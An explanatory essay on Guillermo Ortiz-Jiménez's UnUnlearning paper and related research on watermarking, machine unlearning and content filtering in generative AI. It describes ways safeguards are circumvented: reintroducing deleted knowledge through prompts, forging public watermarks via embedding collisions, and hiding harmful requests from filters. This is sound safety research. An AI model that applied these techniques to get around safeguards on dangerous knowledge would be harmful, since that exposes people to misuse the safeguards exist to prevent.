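# Guillermo Ortiz-Jimenez on why unlearning cannot regulate what generative AI produces

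## The researcher and the idea of making a model forget

Guillermo Ortiz-Jiménez is a machine learning researcher at Google DeepMind who wrote the 2024 paper *UnUnlearning* with eight others. *UnUnlearning* argues that deleting knowledge from a language model does not stop the model from using that knowledge once someone supplies it in a prompt. It concludes that a developer who wants to control what a model produces will also have to check the model's inputs and outputs, even if the deletion is thorough.

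Ortiz-Jiménez studied telecommunications engineering at the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid and electrical engineering at TU Delft. He then spent five years on a doctorate under Pascal Frossard at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, where he studied why deep learning works as well as it does and when it breaks. He finished in 2023. In 2022 he also spent half a year in Philip Torr's group at Oxford and a few months as an intern at Google Research in Zürich. According to his CV, he joined Google DeepMind in London in January 2024, and a paper from October 2025 still lists him there. His website lists two interests, which are tools that make AI models more reliable and safe, and the science of how edits to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) change its behaviour. The second includes his doctoral work on task arithmetic, a way of adding or removing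 skills by editing weights, and the question of whether a model can forget.

### Marking what a model has made

Two of his papers at DeepMind take a different approach to AI content, which is to label it. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe the system that puts an invisible watermark on all of Google's AI-generated imagery, and they list Ortiz-Jiménez as a core contributor. The system consists of two neural networks. An encoder $f$ takes a finished image $x$ and returns a nearly identical one that carries the mark. A decoder $g$ takes any image and reports whether the mark is there. The basic training problem is

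$$\min_{f,g}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau}\big[\ell(g(\tau(f(x))),+1)+\ell(g(\tau(x)),-1)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,f(x))\le\epsilon$$

Here $\tau$ is a random everyday alteration such as cropping or compression, $\ell$ is a penalty for a wrong answer, and $d$ measures how different two images look. Training penalizes the pair of networks when the decoder misses a mark on an altered image and when it reports a mark on an unmarked one. The constraint keeps the mark invisible. Relaxing $\epsilon$ makes the mark more likely to survive alterations but easier to see, and this trade-off gets worse if the mark must also carry a payload, a short hidden message that can distinguish one source from another. To test invisibility, the team put marked and unmarked versions side by side and tried to pick out the marked one. They wanted their success rate to be within ten percentage points of the 50% expected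 from guessing.

The encoder works after generation and needs no access to the model that made the image, so one system can cover every model Google has now or builds later. At the time of the paper, the encoder had marked over ten billion images and video frames. Google's count for SynthID had passed 180 billion images and videos by October 2026, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026), and OpenAI began adding the mark to its own images in May 2026.

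Gowal and colleagues say that perfect security is impossible and aim instead to make the important attacks difficult and expensive. Limiting how often anyone can query the decoder helps, because an attacker with unlimited access could keep adjusting an image until the mark disappeared. But outsiders then cannot examine the decoder and have to trust its owner's answer.

In *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*, Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025) asked whether a watermark could do without that secrecy. They wanted a mark that is robust (it survives ordinary handling), unforgeable (nobody can produce it without the owner's secret key) and publicly detectable (the whole detection procedure can be published, and anyone can run it without limit). Existing tools have only some of these properties. C2PA, an industry standard that attaches a signed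 record of a file's history, is unforgeable and publicly detectable, but the record is easily removed, often by accident. Watermarks such as SynthID are robust but depend on restricted access to the detector.

Their construction starts from digital signatures. The holder of a secret key computes a signature from a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Hiding an image's signature inside the image changes the image, so the signature no longer matches. A simple fix is to sign the colour values without their last binary digits and write the signature into those digits. This version is provably unforgeable and anyone can check it, but it is fragile because almost any processing scrambles the last digits.

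For a robust version, Fairoze and colleagues sign an embedding of the image instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a picture and that stays roughly constant when someone crops or compresses the picture. The owner signs the embedding and hides both it and the signature in the image with an ordinary robust watermark. A checker extracts the two, verifies the signature with the public key, and tests whether the signed embedding is close to a fresh one computed from the picture at hand. The researchers prove that the combination has all three properties if the signature, the watermark and the embedding each work as intended. A forger would need to fake a signature or find two different pictures whose embeddings match.

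In practice the forger can do the latter. Because the detector is public, the forger has the embedding network and can calculate which tiny pixel changes push a picture's embedding toward any chosen target. The forger can then reuse a genuine image's valid signature on a fake. The authors tested a standard attack of this kind on leading embedding networks, measuring how well each distinguished altered copies of a picture from unrelated pictures. The best version of one network, SSCD, scored 0.986 without an attack, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. After changes of at most 4 steps out of 255 per colour value, it scored 0.057, so it got the comparison backwards nearly every time.

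This has some precedent outside the lab. In 2021 Apple put an embedding network called NeuralHash on its customers' devices to detect images of child abuse, and attacks that forced collisions soon appeared. Fairoze and colleagues did find that networks with better clean scores resisted the attack somewhat better. This is their main reason for optimism, though they call the correlation weak. They are less worried about storage, because although the shortest widely used signature they consider takes 384 bits and a publicly available watermark could carry only roughly 200, the image could hold a pointer to a database instead.

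Google has since opened its detector to everyone. It covers images, video and audio from Google and from partners including OpenAI and NVIDIA, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*. Users upload a file and receive a verdict, but Rijo (2026) notes in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that bulk queries are barred. So the detector is not public in the sense of the 2025 definition, which requires unlimited use of a detector with no secrets in it.

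Even a perfect watermark would only show where content came from. The encoder marks a picture that already exists, so it does not prevent anyone from making a copy of a film studio's character. A missing watermark also does not prove that a person made the picture. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that a check with the company's tool is inconclusive when it finds no signal, since people can strip the signals out. Anyone who wants to prevent certain content from appearing has to act earlier, on the model or on its inputs and outputs. Unlearning is a proposal for acting on the model.

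### From deletion requests to dangerous knowledge

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds chosen data, knowledge or skills. Its original, modest purpose was to help companies comply with Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which gives people a right to demand that companies erase their personal data. A company can easily delete a row from a database, but it may also have trained a model on that row, and researchers have often read Article 17 as covering the model too. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, date the idea of meeting such requests through unlearning to around 2016, and note that this reading of the law is still disputed. If it is right, a company that can't unlearn the data would have to scrap or retrain its model. Scrapping a whole model because one person out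 of thousands objects would be extreme, and retraining it after every request would be ruinously expensive.

Exact unlearning leaves the model as it would have been had the chosen data never been in the training set. Retraining from scratch achieves this, and so do some methods that need less computation. Suppose a bank splits its customer records into ten groups, trains a small model on each, and decides loan applications by a vote of the ten. When one customer asks for erasure, the bank deletes her record and retrains only the model that used it. The other nine were never trained on her data, so the unlearning is exact. But the bank must have planned for this before training. As Bogen and colleagues point out, nobody can convert an existing model such as Meta's Llama 3 405B to such a scheme.

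Approximate unlearning (*UnUnlearning* calls it "inexact") adjusts the weights of the existing model and only approximates that result. A bank with one large model might estimate how much the customer's record changed the weights during training, then shift them back by that amount. This takes much less computation than retraining. Some methods come with a proof that the adjusted model is close to a retrained one, but the proofs rest on assumptions that real systems may not meet, and the guarantee is usually probabilistic. Nearly all of these methods were developed for models that sort inputs into fixed categories, and they are not easily applied to models that generate text or images.

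Generative models pose a harder problem that more computing power does not solve. A customer record is a discrete item that a developer can find and delete, but "how to synthesize a toxic molecule" is a pattern that a model can learn from many harmless documents, and no list of files corresponds to it. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image model trained without copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. The only traces of the character in its training data came from personal photographs, yet the model could still draw him on request. Deleting more widely would help, but to be sure that a model could not produce Spider-Man, a developer might have to remove comic books, spiders, and the colours red and blue from its training data.

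Partly for this reason, the word "unlearning" has come to cover two goals: removal, which takes information out of the weights, and suppression, which stops a model from producing something whether or not the weights still hold it. Most methods called unlearning for generative AI do suppression. They train the model a little further to make unwanted answers less likely, without guaranteeing that those answers never appear. The difference matters legally, because suppression may not comply with a statute that orders the deletion of someone's data, but it may be enough to address a complaint about what a model produces.

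The usual tests make it hard to tell whether a model has lost knowledge or only stopped showing it. Researchers mostly judge an unlearning method by prompting the model afterwards. In safety work they often use WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and cyber risks, and count a lower score as success, although a low score is equally consistent with either explanation.

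In content filtering, the developer checks what users send and what the model returns, and blocks whatever breaks a rule, without changing the model's weights. Many filters are machine learning models too, and they make errors. They also need to recognise what they block, so a filter that catches pictures of Spider-Man has probably been trained on pictures of Spider-Man. A company could remove the character from its image model and still need to keep information about him elsewhere in the system.

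Bogen and colleagues report that research papers, policy briefs and media coverage increasingly presented unlearning as a general-purpose tool for privacy, copyright and safety. They are critics of the idea, and one of them, Ilia Shumailov, is the first author of *UnUnlearning*, so their account is not independent support for that 2024 paper. Still, the appeal is easy to reconstruct. A copyright owner can already ask a website to take a work down, and unlearning looked like the equivalent for a model. To regulators worried about weapons, it seemed to offer a way to remove a dangerous capability, which sounds much safer than blocking access to it. It also seemed to suit models whose developers publish the weights, because anyone who downloads such a model can run it without the developer's filters, but a deletion, if it worked, would still apply to the downloaded copy.

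The problem with that hope is that language models can also use information their weights don't contain. Given a page of grammar and a short word list for an invented language, a model may translate a sentence it has never seen, without any change to its weights. This ability to use information or instructions in the prompt is called in-context learning. It is a large part of what makes these models useful, but *UnUnlearning* argues that removed knowledge can also come back this way.

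## How removed knowledge returns through the prompt

*UnUnlearning* is a short conceptual paper with no experiments. It covers the use of unlearning to regulate content, meaning what a model may produce or help someone do, and does not address its use for privacy. The authors see a promise behind much recent work that if a model lacks a malicious capability, nobody can use it for the corresponding malicious purpose. They agree that unlearning can control what a model learns from its training. But the promise is about how people use the model after training, when the prompt can also give it knowledge.

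Such rules target what Ortiz-Jimenez and coauthors call impermissible knowledge, which is knowledge that a developer or regulator does not want a model to use. Their examples include unlicensed copyrighted material, inaccurate information and malicious information. They call it ununlearning when someone brings this knowledge into a model through its prompt after a developer has deleted it or kept it out of training.

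### Deleting data and deleting a capability

Someone who wants unlearning for privacy can name the training data to remove, such as one bank customer's records. A model that never learned from those records might still guess things about her from other people's. Bogen and colleagues think this may be acceptable if her complaint was that she never consented to the use of her data, as long as the guess is based on data the company had permission to use.

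Someone who wants to regulate content names a capability, such as helping to build a weapon. Success then depends on what anyone can get the model to do, which even a perfect record of the training documents cannot establish. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, draw a similar line. They describe knowledge as localized information, such as a particular fact, and a capability as something that emerges when many pieces of knowledge combine, which makes it much harder to trace to particular training examples. They consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning because it involves specific, identifiable data. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) reports a more recent proposal to separate the problem of deletion, which is defined by a dataset, from the problem of controlling behaviour, which is defined by a policy.

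### The tiger example

The authors' worked example is about animals. Suppose a model knows some simple features and builds concepts out of them:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{cat}&=\text{ear}+\text{eye}+\text{tail}\\ \text{tiger}&=\text{cat}+\text{big}+\text{striped}\\ \text{zebra}&=\text{big}+\text{striped}+\text{galloping}\end{aligned}$$

Suppose a regulator bans the concept of a tiger, and the developer removes every trace of it from the model's weights. A user then writes that a tiger is a big, striped cat and asks a question about tigers. The model still represents the concepts "big", "striped" and "cat", so it can combine them to reconstruct the concept of a tiger and answer.

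The developer could try to delete more, but each of the five features that define "tiger" also helps define another animal. Deleting ears, eyes or tails would damage the model's concept of a cat, and deleting "big" or "striped" would damage its concept of a zebra. Even this might not work for long, since the user could explain what stripes are. The authors are also concerned about weapons, where the features are pieces of ordinary science. Bogen and colleagues give the example of high-school chemistry, which is enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules but which hardly anyone would want to delete from a general-purpose model.

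Most real knowledge is harder to describe briefly than the tiger in this example. One line is enough for a tiger because the model already has all the concepts in the description. The text of a novel can't be condensed that way, so a user who wants to restore it has to paste it into the prompt.

The authors express the general condition for ununlearning as

$$M(X)\approx M'(\text{prompt}+X)$$

$M$ is the original model, and $M'$ is the model after the developer has unlearned $X$. The letter $X$ stands for both the removed knowledge and a task that requires it. The condition holds when the unlearned model, given the task and a suitable prompt, behaves about as the original model did on the task alone. For instance, the original model can identify whether a photograph shows a tiger, and the unlearned model gives the same answer once the definition precedes the question.

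This condition does not depend on how the developer produced $M'$. Even exact unlearning only guarantees how training data affected the weights, and the prompt is not training data. A model trained without any data about tigers can still learn what a tiger is from a definition in the prompt. An unlearning algorithm that came closer to retraining would therefore not help. The developer would have to weaken in-context learning, either generally or for this one subject.

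The condition is loose because it sets no limit on the length of the prompt and no threshold for "approximately equal". If the prompt contains the complete answer, any model that can copy text will satisfy the condition, so that case tells us very little. It is more worrying when a short prompt restores a lot of knowledge, as the one-line definition of a tiger does.

Ortiz-Jimenez and his co-authors also argue that imperfect unlearning can only make matters worse, because an approximate method may leave some of the removed knowledge in the weights, so the user has less to supply in the prompt. This assumes that the method leaves in-context learning intact, which is not a safe assumption. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) found that six approximate methods also weakened models' ability to use the removed material when a prompt supplied it.

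### Filters, refusals and blame

Because knowledge can come back with the prompt, the authors call for content filtering even after exact unlearning. They also say that filtering has limits, and later theory supports them. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved under cryptographic assumptions that for some models, no filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones if it runs much faster than the model. Roughly, the harmful request is hidden in a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter does not. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in the proof are contrived, so the result rules out a guarantee that such filters work for every model but does not measure how often real filters fail.

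An alternative is to leave the knowledge in the model and teach it that the subject is forbidden. The model could then recognise a tiger from its description and decline to discuss it. Ortiz-Jimenez and co-authors object that the developer has to foresee the harm. A rule against tigers does not cover another dangerous animal that nobody thought of, even if the model could assemble it from the same features. A refusal can also give information away. If someone describes ten combinations of features and the model helps with nine of them, the person learns which combination matters.

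Deleting a model's knowledge of a subject also makes it harder for the model to refuse requests about it. Barez and colleagues warn that removing knowledge with both good and bad uses can create blind spots in a model's safety mechanisms. In their example, a model that has lost its detailed understanding of security vulnerabilities fails to identify and avoid similar ones in a new setting. Likewise, a model with no concept of a tiger has no basis for refusing when a user begins to describe one, so deletion increases reliance on the outside filter.

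Ortiz-Jimenez and his coauthors last raise the question of who is responsible for the output, which they do not settle. When a model recites a recipe it learned in training, the developer's contribution is fairly clear. In ununlearning, the user adds the forbidden information to the general competence the developer provided, and perhaps neither would have been enough alone.

Bogen and colleagues describe an even harder case. A user knows everything needed to make a toxic molecule except one innocuous detail about a chemical reaction, and the model supplies it. That answer alone contains nothing harmful for a filter to detect. They argue that no technical method can control what people do with a model's outputs, and they want judges and regulators to ask whether a developer took reasonable steps rather than expect perfect results.

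### Supplied by the user or derived by the model

The tiger argument treats two different situations as one. In the first, the user supplies the missing knowledge, such as the definition of a tiger. In the second, the user supplies nothing important, and the model derives the missing knowledge from what it still has. The second seems worse for safety because it can help someone who knows nothing about the subject. It also suggests that the developer deleted too little, whereas in the first situation the user can restore the knowledge even after a perfect deletion.

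Barez and colleagues worry mostly that a model might rebuild a removed capability by recombining harmless knowledge, for example by reconstructing a security exploit from basic programming concepts. There was already some evidence that models can make inferences of this general kind. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether a model could infer censored knowledge from hints scattered across its training documents. In one test, models trained only on the outcomes of individual coin flips could report whether the coin was biased.

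Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give a formal account for facts that follow from each other by logic. Let $\mathcal{K}$ be the facts a model knows, $U$ the facts that an unlearning method removes, and $\mathcal{R}$ a set of rules of inference. Write $\Omega$ for everything that follows from a set of facts under those rules, including the facts themselves. A method deeply unlearns a fact $k$ if

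$$k\notin\Omega(\mathcal{K}\setminus U,\ \mathcal{R})$$

If a developer deletes the fact that Camila Flores has a child called Wyatt Ross, the model may still know that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father. In this study's invented families, the deleted fact follows from those two facts, so the developer also has to remove at least one of them. The developer can usually choose which supporting facts to remove. Wu and colleagues tried four common unlearning methods on four models. When removing a single fact, the methods either left it deducible or destroyed more than 20% of the unrelated facts.

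Newer work tries to choose more carefully which supporting facts to remove. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) search a model for chains of facts that lead to the target. They weight each supporting fact by the model's confidence in it, then remove the set with the lowest total weight that breaks every chain. They report that this produces much deeper forgetting than deleting the target alone and does less damage than deleting all the supporting facts. This makes damage to related knowledge, as in the tiger example, look less inevitable, because a fact in a family tree may support little other knowledge, while "striped" supports a good deal. However, the method can break only the chains it finds, and it doesn't protect against a user who types the missing fact into the prompt.

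In many real cases, the user will supply some of the information and the model will derive the rest. Bogen and colleagues imagine a model that has undergone exact unlearning of one person's data but has learned from the records of similar people. A user enters the person's address and demographic details, and the model infers something about that person's health. An input filter is less likely to catch this than pasted forbidden text, because the prompt need not contain anything secret.

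### Whether such a user needs the model

One objection to *UnUnlearning* is that a person who can supply the forbidden knowledge hardly needs the model. But the person need not supply it, since many models now have search tools that can fetch the text from the web and put it in the prompt. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, a study of models trained without documents on biological threats, cite *UnUnlearning* for the point that a model does not have to know harmful information to provide it. They also note that if a search tool can find the text, a person could use the same tool without the model, so the model probably adds little.

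The objection seems right when the person only wants the text. If someone pastes in a chapter and the model repeats it, the person has gained nothing. The objection is less convincing when the text is hard to use. Bogen and colleagues describe a user who has obtained a recipe for a toxic molecule elsewhere but does not understand its finer points, which the model then explains. Similarly, a person who can define a tiger in one line may still want a model to find every tiger in a million photographs. The objection gets weaker as models become better at reasoning, because having a text becomes weaker evidence of what its owner could have done alone. Bogen and colleagues leave open the factual question of how much a model adds to an ordinary search engine in dangerous fields.

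Some users also have a legitimate reason to bring removed knowledge back. Peng and colleagues describe someone who gives a model a copyrighted book chapter, or their own personal records, and wants help with it. The developer may have had to erase that material from the weights, but the request is still legitimate. A filter that blocked everything the developer had unlearned would block these requests too.

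### Models that anyone can download

Filtering is a much weaker remedy when a developer publishes a model's weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) leaves filters for harmful outputs out of its agenda, partly because users can trivially disable them in such models. Bogen and colleagues point out that anyone who builds a product on published weights has to add a filter themselves. A company with a reputation to protect will probably do so, but a person who plans to do harm won't, so *UnUnlearning* offers little against the people who matter most to its argument.

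That makes removal more important for these models, even though it is incomplete. Someone who downloads a model that lacks certain knowledge has to find the missing text and judge whether it is good. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and test questions cost over $200,000 to make, and suggest that the cost of good data could hold back an attacker who wants to retrain a model. The obstacle is probably smaller for an attacker who uses the prompt, since one relevant document might be enough. O'Brien and colleagues expect that managing the risks of open models may also require monitoring and other measures outside the model.

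*UnUnlearning* shows that unlearning is not sufficient for content regulation, but unlearning can still be useful. A model that cannot explain a dangerous procedure to a novice is safer than one that can, even if an expert could restore the knowledge. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", acknowledges that even suppression, or stopping a model from answering, is often enough when the only goal is to control its outputs.

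Removal can even make filtering easier for a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could leave dual-use knowledge out of the model and store it in a separate database that the model could consult only for trusted users. A vetted biologist, for example, would get full answers that a stranger would not. The scheme depends on in-context learning, because the model must use knowledge that is not in its weights.

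## What later experiments and critics found

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) contains no experiments, but its argument implies several testable predictions. A model should be able to use knowledge it never learned when a prompt supplies it. A model should also be able to rebuild some removed knowledge from what it still has. Imperfect unlearning should leave a developer worse off than exact unlearning. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 fairly clearly confirm that models can use supplied knowledge. The evidence on rebuilding is mixed, and the evidence on imperfect unlearning mostly contradicts that prediction.

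### Models that never read the material

For one subject, O'Brien and colleagues came close to building the models that exact unlearning would produce. They trained several language models from scratch, all with the same design and 6.9 billion weights. They trained one on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of ordinary text, and the others on the same collection after filtering out documents related to biological threats. As a fairly harmless stand-in for the dangerous knowledge, they used the specialist biology that the WMDP questions cover.

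The filter started with a list of about 6,000 technical terms. Its stricter version removed every document that contained at least two of them, which was 8 to 9% of the collection. In a less strict version, a small classifier rechecked the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones.

A model can beat chance on WMDP without knowing the subject. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, while random guessing should score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that hides the options and compares the probability the model assigns to each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

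The test that matters most for ununlearning used 1,000 abstracts of biology papers. O'Brien and colleagues had another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write multiple-choice questions that an expert could answer from memory but a non-expert could answer only with the abstract. They tested every model with and without the abstracts. They report that the filtered model scored near chance without the abstracts, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when both had them. They suggest that a small gap remained because the best answers draw on both the weights and the prompt.

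This is good evidence for the 2024 claim that even exact unlearning leaves a model able to use what a prompt supplies. But the test is easy, because the abstract contains the answer and nothing in the prompt is misleading or irrelevant. A model can pass by finding the right sentence, which is much easier than using it to plan an experiment. The models were also small and had no training in following instructions, so the study doesn't show how well a stronger model would reason with a whole literature it had never seen.

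O'Brien and colleagues then added a suppression method called circuit breaking, which trains the model a little further on two sets of text. The training keeps the network's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes) as they were on harmless text, but pushes them in a direction unrelated to the original on text about the forbidden subject, which scrambles the processing. With this addition, the filtered models were less likely to answer the biology questions correctly, even when the abstract was in the prompt.

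A developer can weaken in-context learning for a single subject, at least in small models. This complicates the conclusion that content filtering is unavoidable, although circuit breaking is arguably a content filter inside the weights. Circuit breaking is also less durable than an outside filter when the developer publishes the model. None of the defences held against a person who both retrained the weights and supplied the text.

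### Rebuilding an algorithm from what is left

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, tested whether models can derive missing knowledge unaided. They made models forget a famous algorithm, then gave them a task that called for it. They tested 20 algorithms this way, including Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network and Strassen's method for multiplying large tables of numbers in fewer steps. Algorithms suit this test because success is easy to check. The model's program has to pass a set of tests within a time limit based on the target algorithm's speed.

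To make a model forget, the researchers first trained it briefly to refuse questions about the algorithm. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a second model judged each answer. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it was readable and revealed nothing about the algorithm, and 0 otherwise. They kept the programming tasks out of this training so that the model would not simply learn to refuse them.

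In the recovery phase, the model could run code and submit a solution. If the solution failed, the model received feedback from a copy of itself and tried again. Each model had 128 attempts per algorithm at each of three levels of help: no hint, a general idea of the approach, or a step-by-step explanation in words. The table shows the average share of successful attempts and, in brackets, the number of algorithms the model recovered at least once.

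| Model | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1% (10) | 38.8% (13) | 72.5% (20) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6% (6) | 13.3% (9) | 46.6% (16) |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35.2% (11) | 40.5% (14) | 73.2% (20) |

Before unlearning, Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Gemma-4-12B could solve almost all the tasks. Afterwards, 9 of the 20 algorithms were not recovered by any model without a hint. Difficulty explains much of the pattern. Between them, the models recovered 11 of the 12 algorithms that a programming-practice site rates at levels 2 and 3, but none of the six rated at levels 4 to 7.

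Hints sometimes helped a great deal. Qwen3-4B-Instruct never recovered Bellman-Ford, a route-finding method, on its own, but succeeded in 83.6% of attempts after a general hint. No model recovered Strassen's method until it was given the step-by-step explanation, after which Gemma-4-12B succeeded 88.3% of the time. That explanation contained the algorithm, so the model only had to turn it into code. The high scores in the last column are therefore further evidence that models can use what they are told. Only the first column measures whether models can derive an algorithm unaided, and they often failed to.

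Even the first column is hard to interpret, because the removal was incomplete. When Zhao and colleagues questioned the unlearned models about the target algorithms, 90 to 96% of answers on average revealed nothing. For Dijkstra's method the figure was only 72 to 82%, so some apparent reinventions may have been recall. The researchers therefore treat the recovery rates as a rough upper bound on the models' ability to invent.

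Unlearning also made the models somewhat worse at unrelated problems, which makes that bound less secure. Gemma-4-12B's average score on AIME25, a mathematics competition test, fell from 82.2 to 68.0. After it unlearned the inverse Burrows-Wheeler transform, a step in undoing a kind of text compression, the score was 45.6. That transform is one of the nine algorithms that no model recovered, and a model this damaged might have failed to invent it for reasons unrelated to the missing knowledge.

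Some failures may be failures of recall, because the models apparently often reach a solution by first naming the algorithm. In a simpler intervention, Zhao and colleagues prevented four reasoning models from writing the algorithm's name. The models had up to 31 billion weights and had not unlearned anything. Their average recovery rate fell by 23.2 percentage points, but they still solved 92.5% of the algorithms at least once, down from 98.8%.

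Without feedback, Qwen3-4B-Thinking tended to stop after a few failures and succeeded in 20.5% of attempts. Feedback from a stronger model made it persist and raised its success rate to 36.6%. This made it more reliable on algorithms it could already find, but the number of different algorithms it recovered stayed at ten.

The best models of late 2026 are far more capable than models with 4 to 12 billion weights, so these results do not set a limit for them. Zhao and colleagues themselves point out that systems such as AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to search for programs, have found algorithms that beat the best human designs on selected tasks. If the ability to derive missing knowledge grows with general reasoning ability, as seems likely, deleting a given set of facts will protect less with each generation of models.

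### When unlearning also damages reading

Peng and colleagues found that imperfect unlearning, as a side effect, makes removed knowledge harder to bring back through the prompt, whereas Shumailov and colleagues had expected it to make matters worse. Peng's team used TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors, whom a model can know about only from the benchmark's training data. They trained two models on this material, used six approximate methods to make them unlearn 5% of it, and then asked about the unlearned part with and without the answer in the prompt.

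All six unlearning methods made Gemma-2B-IT, the smaller model, worse at using answers given in the prompt, with losses of 15.5% to 100% of its earlier performance. On Qwen3-8B, five of the six caused losses of 13.4% to 100%. In one example, the prompt explained how an invented Kuwaiti author drew on his childhood in his books, then asked how he did so. After unlearning with a method called RMU, Gemma-2B-IT replied with a single syllable repeated over and over.

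Peng and colleagues attribute this to the way most of the methods penalize the model for producing the unwanted content, a penalty that spreads to cases where the content comes from the prompt. Barez and colleagues cite a related finding that much of the effect of methods like RMU comes from random noise that enters the network's processing when the subject appears. The model may still have the knowledge, but it stops working properly whenever the subject comes up.

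One method, UNDIAL, trains the model toward different answers instead of penalizing the old ones. It did much less harm to the model's reading, but the model also forgot less. Without help from the prompt, Gemma-2B-IT's answers still scored 0.39 out of 1 for correctness after UNDIAL, compared with 0.00 after RMU.

Peng and colleagues regard the damage as a defect and repair it with an extra term in training. The new objective, which training minimizes, is

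$$\mathcal{J}(w)=-\lambda_f L_f(w)+\lambda_r L_r(w)+\lambda_c\,\mathcal{C}(w)$$

Here $w$ is the model's weights. $L_f$ is the model's error on the material it should forget, and the minus sign means training increases it. $L_r$ is the error on everything the model should keep. The new term $\mathcal{C}$ measures how far the model's answers differ from the original model's when the prompt includes the forgotten fact. The three $\lambda$ values set how much each goal counts. In effect, the model learns to keep using the fact when the prompt supplies it but not to recall it otherwise.

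The researchers added this term to three of the methods. The average score with the answer supplied rose from 0.54 to 0.98 on Gemma-2B-IT and from 0.62 to 0.97 on Qwen3-8B. Forgetting got slightly worse in some cases. With a method called NPO, for example, Gemma-2B-IT's score without the answer rose from 0.19 to 0.25.

Whether this is a repair depends on the purpose of the unlearning. Someone who wants help with their own records cannot use a model that breaks down, but a regulator worried about weapons might want the model to break down. A developer can include the extra term when removing personal data and leave it out when removing dangerous knowledge.

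Relying on this damage as a safeguard would be rash, however. It was an unintended effect of methods designed for another purpose, and the test covered short facts about fictional people. Knowledge of chemistry is connected to far more of the other information in a model. Peng and colleagues also used models with at most 8 billion weights and trained them for up to 20 passes over the data instead of the benchmark's usual 5, which may have worsened the damage.

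Still, the result fits the circuit-breaking experiment. Models trained without documents on a subject could use text about it when the text was supplied, while several methods that suppress the subject interfered with this. A method closer to exact unlearning can therefore be worse at blocking supplied knowledge. This is an exception to the 2024 argument, which treats exact unlearning as the best case for content regulation.

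### How critics have used the argument

Cooper, Bogen and colleagues make the fullest use of the argument in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. Five of the nine people who wrote *UnUnlearning* also worked on this paper, though Ortiz-Jiménez did not. Cooper and colleagues treat ununlearning as one case of a broader mistake, confusing what is in a model with what the model can produce. In discussing safety, they add that the usual test, WMDP, would miss ununlearning because its fixed questions leave no room for a user to bring in information and reason with it. The open-book test by O'Brien and colleagues partly fills that gap.

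Their own argument is mostly about the law, and it does not depend on anyone reintroducing unlearned knowledge. One of their examples is a 2019 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union that Google had to keep certain results out of searches for a person's name on its European sites. Google did not necessarily have to delete the underlying data. Suppression can satisfy the ruling and need not be perfect, since the court accepted measures that "seriously discourage" people from reaching the information.

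Copyright is harder because it depends on how someone uses the output. A parody of Spider-Man may be lawful while a close copy sold as a substitute is not. No unlearning method can distinguish the two, and courts also struggle to do so. Removing the character from a model would block both uses, and a user could then restore both by supplying a picture of him.

Cooper and colleagues compare the hope for a model that can do "everything but X" to what the computer scientist Ed Felten called the fallacy of the almost-general-purpose computer. A toaster cannot design a bioweapon, but it has few uses besides making toast. A machine useful for nearly everything will also be useful for some of what its makers wanted to exclude. Cooper and colleagues doubt that unlearning techniques will improve much soon.

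Barez and colleagues cite the 2024 paper only once, as evidence that prompts can extract unlearned knowledge from a model. The paper's argument is slightly different, because ununlearning also works when the model has no such knowledge left to extract.

Barez and colleagues' own objection concerns knowledge with both good and bad uses. The details of a software vulnerability help an engineer fix it as much as they help an intruder exploit it. Deleting the details withholds them from both, so Barez and colleagues want to control access according to context. They also worry that a model that has lost one route to a dangerous chemical may find another that is harder to detect, but they report no experiment testing this. The failures that Zhao and colleagues observed make it seem less likely for small models but offer little reassurance about large ones.

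### The case for removing knowledge anyway

Both groups of critics conclude that unlearning can be one tool among several. The best argument for using it is that it can still limit misuse when the other tools fail. Filters sometimes miss a harmful request, and a single miss may be enough for the user to get the answer, unless the model lacks the information and the user has to supply it. O'Brien and colleagues argue that even a model whose safeguards have all failed is unlikely to help much if it contains little knowledge of the subject.

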